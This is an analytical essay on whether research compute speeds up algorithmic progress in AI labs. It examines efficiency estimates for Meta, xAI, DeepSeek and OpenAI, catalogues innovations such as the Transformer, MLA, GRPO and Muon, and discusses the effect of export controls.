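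Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last, or about 3.5 times a year. Oddly, all of the gain came between the first and second of the three periods. The study leaves out reasoning models, which started to appear in the last period and were its largest innovation. Including the ten reasoning models in the data would make frontier progress look less dependent on scale, although compute would remain the largest factor.

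For modest scores, efficiency mattered more than scale. At the start of the period, the smallest model from the ten companies to pass 15% was Google's Flan-UL2. By the end, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passed 15% with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer's own advantage contributed about equally to this reduction.

Models from the same developer also differ a lot in efficiency. After accounting for release period and compute, a developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as its model at the 10th. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, it is 186 times as efficient. Some of this spread has little to do with efficient training, because many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model and the study counts the same pretraining compute for each. A version fine-tuned for conversation may score worse at mathematics than one fine-tuned for mathematics,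 even though they share nearly all of their training.

Mertens and colleagues came closer to testing whether large labs find better algorithms when they compared each developer's compute factor with the average size of its models. Developers with ten times larger models had compute factors 6.6 points lower, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether developers that train larger models tend to have better algorithms.

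### Errors in the compute figures

DeepSeek is at the bottom of the full ranking, which is surprising for a lab famous for efficiency. Its low rank seems to come largely from a counting mistake. Mertens and colleagues assign DeepSeek-V3 10^25.8 operations, which is what the rule of six gives for all 671 billion of its parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 18 times lower and close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

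The training time confirms the lower figure. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI. To reach the higher figure of 10^25.8 operations in that time, each chip would have needed to run at about three times its maximum speed.

If the same correction applied to all of DeepSeek's large models, their factor relative to Meta would rise from 7 to more than 130. DeepSeek would go from a quarter of OpenAI's efficiency to four times OpenAI's. So whether compute-poor DeepSeek looks more or less efficient than compute-rich OpenAI depends on how parameters are counted.

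The study's estimate of OpenAI's compute is probably too high as well. It puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the start of 2025, shortly before the model came out. At 40% of their theoretical speed, all of those chips would have needed about ten months for this one run. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for large closed models are guesses from outside the labs. Errors of this size could completely reorder the compute-rich labs.

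These errors also weaken the result about the frontier. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of scale to its lead over Llama 2 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the total. As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the guessed figures, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model of the last period. In that analysis, scale seems to contribute 1.5 of a 1.8 rise in log-odds. With V3's compute corrected and the same slope, it contributes only about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the rise. More compute clearly helps, but the study doesn't establish that it accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance.

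The developers at the top of the full ranking benefit from a different kind of undercounting. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parameters from a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what remained to imitate the original. The study's compute figure includes this short retraining but not the training of the larger model. Other companies' models wrote much of the text that Microsoft used to train its Phi models. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the possible ingredients of a secret sauce, so leaving out this compute is consistent with their definition. But help from a larger model is different from a better algorithm, and Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their analysis for that reason.

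The regression also assumes that shared progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a method helps large models more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the estimated effect of compute includes part of the method's benefit.

### Why the study can't settle the question

Even with perfect data, comparing efficiency with model size would not show whether research compute speeds up algorithmic progress. The developer effects measure each company's average efficiency over two and a half years, not how fast it improved. These averages are still worth comparing because, under the research equation, extra compute should eventually produce a lasting lead in efficiency rather than a lasting difference in growth.

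A more serious problem is that the study measures training compute instead of research compute. Microsoft and Nvidia had vast numbers of chips but mostly released small models in these years. Their researchers could have run many more experiments than one would guess from the size of those models. Using efficiency levels as evidence about the effect of research compute would require comparing them with the compute each developer spent on experiments, and the study has no data on that.

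Testing whether compute-rich developers improve faster would take a different regression. The analyst would estimate a separate effect for each developer in each period and turn it into an efficiency level A, using the same formula as for compute factors. The growth of this level from one period to the next would then be the outcome:

log(A_j,t+1 / A_j,t) = τ_t + b · log(E_j,t) + d · log(L_j,t) − g · log(A_j,t) + u_j,t

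E is the compute that developer j spends on experiments in period t, L is the number of its researchers, τ is the general pace of the industry, and u is the residual. If b is above zero, a lab with more research compute improves faster than an equally efficient lab with the same number of researchers. The equation has to include current efficiency because further improvements are harder to find for a lab that is ahead.

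Better algorithms could also lead to more compute, since a lab that has them may sell more, raise more money and then buy more chips. The best test would use changes in compute unrelated to a lab's results, such as a delayed data centre or a new export rule. It would also have to exclude distilled models, or at least count their teacher models' compute.

No published study seems to have run this regression. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let developer effects change over time. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency within labs first in their list of the biggest unknowns about AI research. They note that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models since 2024 and that nobody has a time series of labs' R&D spending. Epoch AI has since supplied part of the missing data by estimating how much compute five large American developers use for research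 and inference combined.

Five labs are very few for such a test, and their compute differs too little. OpenAI had about 2.9 times as much as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If their research compute differed by the same ratio, and they had equal staff and started with equally good algorithms, a compute exponent of 0.45 would mean that OpenAI at first improved 1.6 times as fast. If SpaceXAI tripled its efficiency in a year, OpenAI would raise its own almost sixfold and finish the year with algorithms about twice as good. A threefold error in the estimate of one model's training compute would be larger than this twofold gap. Adding labs with a tenth of the compute would make the effect easier to see, but outsiders know even less about most of these labs' research spending.

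### Meta

Without the proper regression, labs with a lot of compute but only modest efficiency are still informative. The research equation allows for such labs, because the productivity constant θ can differ between them. With the values from the earlier example, a lab with ten times another's research compute has algorithms 2.8 times as good. If it is also only a third as productive, because of bad management or a poor choice of projects, its algorithms are slightly worse. A few such labs therefore show that compute doesn't guarantee good algorithms, but they don't refute the idea that it helps.

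Meta is the clearest case of low efficiency. Training Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took about 30.84 million GPU hours on H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, performed about as well on standard benchmarks with an eleventh of the GPU hours, on less powerful chips. Meta's compute figures are more reliable than most because it published the sizes of the model and its training dataset. The errors in the study by Mertens and colleagues mostly make other labs look worse, so Meta's low rank among large models is probably real.

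Caution is part of the explanation. Meta chose a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, because such models are easier to train reliably, although a mixture-of-experts design would have saved a lot of compute. Epoch AI suggests that compute-rich labs may stay with methods they trust because a risky method that fails is many times more expensive when the training run is many times larger.

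It is also unclear how much compute Meta's researchers had. The company owned many chips but used a large number of them for recommendations and advertising. In July 2025, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, described Meta as moving from "GPU-poor" to having an extremely large amount of compute per researcher. Epoch AI notes that the compute of Meta's AI lab is still hard to estimate because Meta owns so much for other purposes. Some of Meta's inefficiency may therefore come from having too little research compute rather than from using it badly.

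Meta's next generation of models, Llama 4, disappointed so badly in 2025 that the company rebuilt its AI organisation. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of its staff. Meta also offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, began building several data-centre sites of more than a gigawatt each, and assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks.

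The first result was Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods reached the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. This is a rare direct report of one lab's algorithmic progress, covering about a year of changes to the model design, the optimiser and the data. A tenfold gain is about what Ho of Epoch AI guesses for the whole industry over the same length of time. But Meta started from a weak model, and some of the gain probably came from adopting what other labs already knew.

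Meta was still not at the frontier. Kan and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open models from Chinese labs with much less compute, on most benchmarks. This is limited evidence about algorithms because Muse Spark may be a fairly small model, in which case its lower scores wouldn't mean Meta's methods were worse.

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus site. *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the model handles unfamiliar tasks better than the trend for Meta's earlier models predicts, and attributes this to a "larger, stronger" base model. At least some of the improvement therefore came from scale. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though part of it will still serve recommendations and advertisements.

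Meta's recovery fits the view that research compute speeds up algorithmic progress, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute because the company also changed its leadership, staff and data within the same few months. A lab that had only hired the new people, or only bought the chips, would have been a much better test.

### xAI

xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, has a similar reputation. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A common explanation is that xAI started late with a lot of money and used huge training runs to make up for methods it hadn't had time to develop. That would be a reasonable choice for a company in a hurry, but it would leave xAI with high training compute and mediocre algorithms.

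The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about Meta. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, xAI has the highest compute factor among large models, but that result depends on guesses about the compute of a few closed models. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 also affect MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress less than critics had thought. Without them, the median stays at 16x a year and the weighted mean falls from about 60x to 44x, so neither model can have been very far from the trend.

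Poor use of hardware could account for some of xAI's reputation. Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a page about an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, suggests that xAI could be getting less than 10% of the theoretical speed of its chips. Idle chips waste time and electricity without adding operations to the training run, so they are a different problem from inefficient algorithms, but they can still distort estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose outsiders calculate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, and assume the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. If they actually ran at 10%, the estimate is four times too high, and the lab's algorithms look four times less efficient than they are. Low utilisation would also mean that xAI got much less research out of its chips than their number suggests.

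SpaceXAI sells $26 billion of computing capacity a year to Anthropic and Google, according to Kan and colleagues. The company may not have enough good ideas to use all its chips itself.

Its models nevertheless improved quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that in August, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index of ten or so tests, 23 points more than Grok 4.3. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, just behind two Anthropic models and only slightly ahead of Kimi K3, from the much poorer Chinese lab Moonshot. The index doesn't control for training compute, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms. As with Meta, several things changed at once. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) lists SpaceX's computing power, its proprietary data and a $60 billion agreement to buy Cursor, a maker of AI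 coding software.

Neither company had caught up with the leaders by the autumn. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the top labs in model performance and development. In late October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took the top five places on a revised version of the index, with a top score of 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50.

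## Which labs made the main innovations and how much compute they needed

Another way to compare labs is by the methods their researchers invented, rather than by their models' scores. Papers that introduce a new method usually describe the experiments behind it, so outsiders can estimate how much compute the inventors used without guessing the size of a closed model.

### The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models

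Google researchers introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Older designs such as the LSTM read a text one word at a time, so chips had to finish each step before starting the next. A Transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which lets chips process them in parallel. The researchers trained their models on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The largest model took three and a half days and 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train. It translated English into French better than a combination of older models that had used about 50 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute levels of 2017, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM.

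Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute. OpenAI's 2020 version was misleading for large models, partly because its researchers had fitted it to small ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments for DeepMind's correction, Chinchilla scaling, used about 10^23 operations. That is about 2,600 times as many as all the experiments in the Transformer paper used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the correction came late partly because finding the mistake required many very large runs.

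OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, but this assumes that nearly all of them went into GPT-4o, a model OpenAI already had. If so, the new method depended more on a strong starting model than on another huge training run. Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI spent on experiments before the method worked.

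### Latent attention, GRPO and Muon

While a language model writes, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier word, which can fill much of a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the compute-poor lab DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, shrinks this store by about 98%, according to *DeepSeek's Technical Playbook*, a practitioner's blog. DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the performance as comparable to that of standard attention. MLA mainly makes models cheaper to run, so an estimate of algorithmic progress based on training compute would miss most of its value. DeepSeek also built on older work, such as multi-query attention, which Google introduced in 2019 to shrink the same store and which, as Epoch AI notes, seemed unimportant until models grew.

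DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also from 2024, reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how good an answer will be. GRPO instead has the first model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the right ones more likely. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that labs often generate far more answers per question with GRPO. This offsets some of the saving.

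The optimiser Muon came from people with much less compute than DeepSeek. Keller Jordan and six co-authors published it in 2024, after an online contest to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. AdamW, the older standard optimiser, scales the adjustment to each of the model's numbers separately. Muon treats the adjustments to a whole layer as one matrix and evens them out, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. The project's page on PyPI, *Muon optimizer*, reports that Muon improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35 and trained a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, $175 buys about 10^20 operations.

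Showing that Muon worked on larger models took much more compute. Researchers at the Chinese lab Moonshot adapted it, found that it needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and used it for a training run of about 10^23 operations. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found a smaller gain, which fell from 1.4x for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. Its fitted curves predict that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

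In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4x up to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With the wrong settings, the gain quickly vanished. They also note that a 2% difference in prediction error can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so small tuning mistakes can change the result. A later comparison, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), found that Muon did better with equal data but that AdamW trained language models faster, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time in the version tested. Z.ai and DeepSeek still adopted Muon for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

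### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models these were based on. This is more systematic than relying on a few famous examples, which can support almost any view of how much compute matters. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

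Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these are ways to do the same calculations faster or divide them among more chips, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The development of one such method used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

The costs of the other innovations vary enormously:

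| Innovation | Inventors | Year | Operations in the reported experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | University researchers in Germany | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention) | University researchers in the US | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeekMoE (a mixture-of-experts design) | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
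| MLA | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | Meta | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

DeepSeek made three of the seven innovations that took more than 10^23 operations. Its MLA took nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the Transformer, so an invention from a compute-poor lab can take a lot of compute. The MLA experiments were still affordable, because they took less than 5% as many operations as the final run of DeepSeek-V3. At that run's speed and $2 per chip-hour, they would have cost about $250,000.

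Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no compute, Barnett finds that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year, but performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so researchers must have been spending more. The training compute of notable models grew faster still, at 4.1-fold a year according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, so innovations came to need less compute relative to the models they were meant to improve.

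If Barnett's trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations on hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. With the chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the work would take about a month and cost about $1.4 million. MiniMax's research compute budget of about $109 million would already pay for dozens of such projects a year.

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that such limits are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

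This conclusion depends heavily on the older innovations. In Barnett's data, a limit of 10^21 operations would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations, including seven of the ten from before 2020 but none of the eight from 2024. The hardware result is weak because Barnett has no hardware figures for 10 of the 12 innovations that took more than 10^22 operations, and these probably needed more chips than most. But researchers under a limit would try to use less compute or run their chips for longer, so the historical figures overstate what they would need.

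The largest gap in the data is failed research. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out abandoned ideas and most later tests on larger models. A footnote in the Transformer paper credits Niki Parmar, one of its authors, with evaluating "countless model variants", far more than the paper reports. If one project in twenty succeeds and each project takes 10^23 operations, each success takes 2 × 10^24 in total, more than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run. A lab with little compute can easily run the experiments behind one successful innovation, but a lab with more compute can run more failed projects along the way.

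### Did the rich labs need their compute?

In Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor labs, Ho argues that many of the most notable innovations came from the labs with the most compute. The examples are scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, all from Google or OpenAI. Ho thinks compute-rich labs are more likely than compute-poor ones to find new methods faster, partly because they can run more experiments.

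Ho also mentions the counterargument that these labs may not have needed much compute to come up with the ideas. Barnett's figures support this for the Transformer. A single H100 could repeat all the reported experiments in a little over a day, and many universities could have afforded eight chips in 2017. The counterargument is much weaker for Chinchilla scaling, because a lab that could train only small models would have had trouble finding the mistake. More generally, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the most important advances tend to depend on scale, and that these advances either didn't help small models or made them slightly worse.

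Ho replies that compute-rich labs made these innovations, regardless of how much compute the innovations required. This is some evidence for the value of compute, but these labs could also afford the best researchers. A lab may also be compute-rich because its earlier inventions attracted money. Three examples are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

We should expect some inventions from labs with little compute even if compute matters a great deal. If ten times the research compute makes a lab 2.8 times as fast, as in the earlier example, a lab with a tenth of another's compute still makes about a quarter of the two labs' combined innovations, and three such labs together make slightly more than the larger one. MLA and GRPO are therefore weak evidence against the idea that compute speeds up research.

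### Scarcity and caution

Some people think a shortage of compute helps algorithmic progress. Ho suggests that it pushes labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while labs with huge training runs tend to prefer proven methods, as Meta did with Llama 3. Barnett expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for innovations that need less compute.

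DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO both save memory or computation, which fits the view that scarce compute speeds up research. But they may only show that scarcity changes what researchers work on. A lab with plenty of chips has less reason to reduce its models' memory use and may get more from work on reasoning or data. Scarcity speeds up research overall only if the compute-poor lab's gains outweigh the discoveries it misses because it can't run larger tests.

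The argument about caution is less convincing given the size of the budgets. Final runs take up a larger share of R&D compute spending at MiniMax than at OpenAI, so a failed one would probably hurt MiniMax more, even though OpenAI would lose more money. OpenAI could also afford a larger test beforehand. DeepSeek itself was cautious, using MLA and DeepSeekMoE in V2 before relying on them for the larger V3. Still, a rich lab may have other reasons for caution, such as the cost of delaying a product with many paying customers.

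### Unpublished innovations

Google published the Transformer in full, but the labs with the most compute now reveal few details of how they train their best models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have less compute, still publish many of their methods. A list of public innovations therefore overstates the share made by labs with less compute. For example, if a lab with more compute makes twenty innovations and publishes two, while a lab with less makes five and publishes all of them, the second lab appears to lead by five to two, although the first made four times as many.

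Barnett's catalogue has this bias because it covers only models whose developers described their methods in detail. Developers also tend to cite their own work, so Barnett thinks the catalogue probably overstates China's share. Of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek.

The number of unpublished innovations could be large. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that save compute, many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and a few of about 10x (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). Four improvements of 1.2x and one of 2x would give about 4x, Amodei's guess for a year's progress, and a lab could find all five without outsiders hearing of any. The same essay suggests that such figures include work that only keeps larger clusters running efficiently, so the true gain from better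 algorithms may be smaller.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who invented something first. If a closed lab had used a method like MLA before May 2024 without publishing it, DeepSeek would still get the credit.

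## DeepSeek and other labs with little compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes the size of its models, the amount of training text and the training time, so outsiders can judge its efficiency with less guesswork than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. Both came close to the best American models at what seemed a very low cost, and the Nasdaq stock index fell by more than 3% on 27 January 2025.

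### What V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China after the first American export controls of October 2022. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get the famous cost estimate of $5.6 million.

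DeepSeek's figure for the chip-hours used to train V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

But $5.6 million is the cost of a single training run. DeepSeek notes that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The policy researchers Heim and Huang pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025 that it also leaves out staff, data and infrastructure. V3 learned to reason partly from the outputs of an R1 model, and the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training probably don't include training that model.

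DeepSeek also had many more chips than it used for this run. Heim and Huang write that it operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s (Nvidia's previous generation), reportedly had a cluster of 50,000 H800s, and could rent more chips through the cloud. The H800 figure is uncertain. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) describes suggestions that DeepSeek had undisclosed compute as unsubstantiated.

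DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI, but plenty for testing ideas at the scale of its own models. If it had 50,000 H800s, V3's final run would have used about 0.6% of a year's capacity. If it had only the A100s, which are about a third as fast, and the 2,048 H800s, the share would be about 6%. Either way, most of its compute was available for other work. The A100 cluster could have run all the reported experiments behind MLA, DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, in about a day and a half.

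### How V3 saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to the eight that score highest for it. Every token also passes through shared experts. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training needs about an eighteenth of the operations it would need if every token used all of them.

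Such a design can fail if the model sends most tokens to a few popular experts, because the chips that hold the other experts then sit mostly idle. Labs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that makes the model more likely to choose it. After each training step, it slightly lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. The bonus doesn't change how much weight an expert's output gets, so it interferes less with learning.

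MLA reduces the amount of data a model stores about earlier tokens. An ordinary Transformer stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values. MLA compresses this information into one much shorter list, stores it with a small record of the token's position, and rebuilds the keys and values when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a reduction of up to 93.3%, somewhat less than the 98% in the practitioner's blog cited earlier. The saving mattered for R1 because its reinforcement learning required the model to write a great many answers.

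DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the data that chips have to move and doubles the H800's top speed, but rounding errors can spoil training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. It reports being the first to show that this works on such a large model. It also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated, which mattered because Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800s to comply with export rules.

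These last two methods save chip-hours rather than operations, so they don't count as algorithmic progress as defined here. They also don't explain most of V3's low cost, which was mainly due to the small number of operations it needed. Training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 35% of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, and only 17% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers.

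### Were V3 and R1 ahead of the trend?

V3 and R1 came out later than the models they matched, so they should have needed less compute even if DeepSeek had no special talent. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a model released t years after another should need g^t times less compute to reach the same capability.

The table applies this to five comparisons, using three yearly rates: the older estimate of 3x, the newer estimate of 6x by Ho and colleagues, and MIRI's median of 16x for labs catching up. The scores come from the Epoch AI Capabilities Index. Most of the compute ratios use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, but the ratio for Llama compares chip-hours.

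| DeepSeek model and American model | Scores | Months between releases | Actual saving | Expected at 3x a year | Expected at 6x a year | Expected at 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and GPT-4 | 133 and 126 | 21 | 6x | 7x | 25x | 142x |
| V3 and Llama 3.1-405B | 133 and 129 | 5 | 11x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 3.3x |
| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 133 and 130 | 6 | 8x | 1.8x | 2.5x | 4.2x |
| R1 and o1 | 140 and 143 | 1 | 10x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
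| R1 (May 2025 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 and 142 | 3 | 8x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.0x |

Whether DeepSeek's V3 beat the usual rate of algorithmic progress depends on which American model it is compared with. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treats V3 as a GPT-4-level model and describes its gains as part of a predictable trend, in which the compute needed halves every eight months. At that rate, the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3 would produce a 6.4-fold saving, and the actual saving was 6.2-fold. But V3 is much better than GPT-4, so this comparison understates DeepSeek's progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to V3 in both date and score. Compared with that model, V3 saved about three times as much compute as progress of 6x a year would explain.

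By Epoch AI's figures, training R1 took a tenth as many operations as training OpenAI's o1 (4 × 10^24 against a guessed 4 × 10^25). R1 came out only a month after o1, but nearly all of o1's estimated compute went into GPT-4o, which OpenAI released seven months before V3. Over those seven months, progress at 6x a year would explain a threefold saving and leave another threefold unexplained. R1 also scored three points lower than o1.

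The main weakness of this comparison is its estimates of the closed models' compute. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet speculative, and Anthropic has since said that public estimates of its models' compute were typically too high. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 used a third of the estimated compute, V3 and R1 were almost exactly on the 6x trend, and the May version of R1 was about 1.7 times ahead of it. Meta's figures are reliable, but Llama 3.1-405B used compute inefficiently, so it was easy to beat.

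If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, DeepSeek was somewhere between on trend and five times ahead of it. A reasonable middle estimate is a twofold lead, or about five months of progress. The lead is smaller when measured against MIRI's catch-up rate, which is the fairer standard for a lab that is following others.

It is surprising that DeepSeek was even on trend with so few chips. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had nearly eight times as much compute as 50,000 H800s would provide. Assuming equal staff, a compute exponent of 0.45 and the long-run lead from the earlier example, OpenAI's algorithms should have been about 2.5 times as good as DeepSeek's, but the table shows no sign of a gap that large. DeepSeek may have had unusually good researchers, a larger share of its chips free for research, or a lot of help from other labs' work.

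DeepSeek is also a selected example, because people study it for its efficiency. Many other labs had just as little compute, and the average progress of all these labs would be better evidence about the effect of compute than the progress of the most successful one.

### Did export controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

Brookings argued in January 2025 that American export controls may have sped up Chinese progress. It reasoned that companies with almost unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers had to invent efficient training methods because they couldn't rely on buying more chips. It expected China to keep the benefit of those methods once it makes its own advanced chips.

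Heim and Huang replied that the controls had hardly begun to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023 and which performed about as well as H100s for DeepSeek's purposes. It had acquired the 10,000 A100s before there were any restrictions. RAND's commentary, which Heim also co-wrote, calls the H800 loophole a mistake that the US government took a year to correct. Without the loophole, DeepSeek might have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed. On the same number of H20s, V3's two-month run would have taken about a year.

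The timing is a strong but incomplete objection to Brookings' argument, because DeepSeek could have expected tighter controls and prepared for them, and the H800's slow connections did force it to find a workaround. But that workaround mostly recovered speed that a lab with H100s would have had anyway. If much of the innovation under export controls is like this, it makes Chinese labs look inventive without putting them ahead.

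Heim and Huang also suggest that DeepSeek needed many chips to develop its efficient methods, because it found them by trial and error. This fits what Barnett found about the experiments behind DeepSeek's innovations, each of which took thousands of times as much compute as the Transformer paper. RAND adds that if scarcity produced better innovation, small start-ups would lead the industry. That doesn't follow, because start-ups also lack staff, data and the compute for large final runs, so they could be excellent at research and still have worse models.

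University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) argues both that DeepSeek exploited gaps in export controls to get good chips and that constraints pushed it towards problems richer companies had neglected. The second claim is plausible, and DeepSeek's later work supports it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is largely about compressing the model's stored memory even further. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that early outside tests pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in capability.

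Even if scarcity did produce new methods, those methods wouldn't necessarily help labs with little compute catch up. Heim and Huang distinguish an access effect, where a better method lets a small lab reach a given capability, from a performance effect, where the same method lets a large lab build a stronger model. A published method that doubles efficiency doubles the effective compute of both DeepSeek and OpenAI.

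### What Chinese lab leaders say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He also said that a twofold gap in training efficiency and another in data efficiency meant that four times the compute was needed for comparable results. Taken literally, this second statement is about algorithms and data, though Heim and Huang present it as an admission of a compute disadvantage. A lab that needs four times the compute for the same result has methods a quarter as efficient. At a rate of 6x a year, that gap is about nine months of algorithmic progress.

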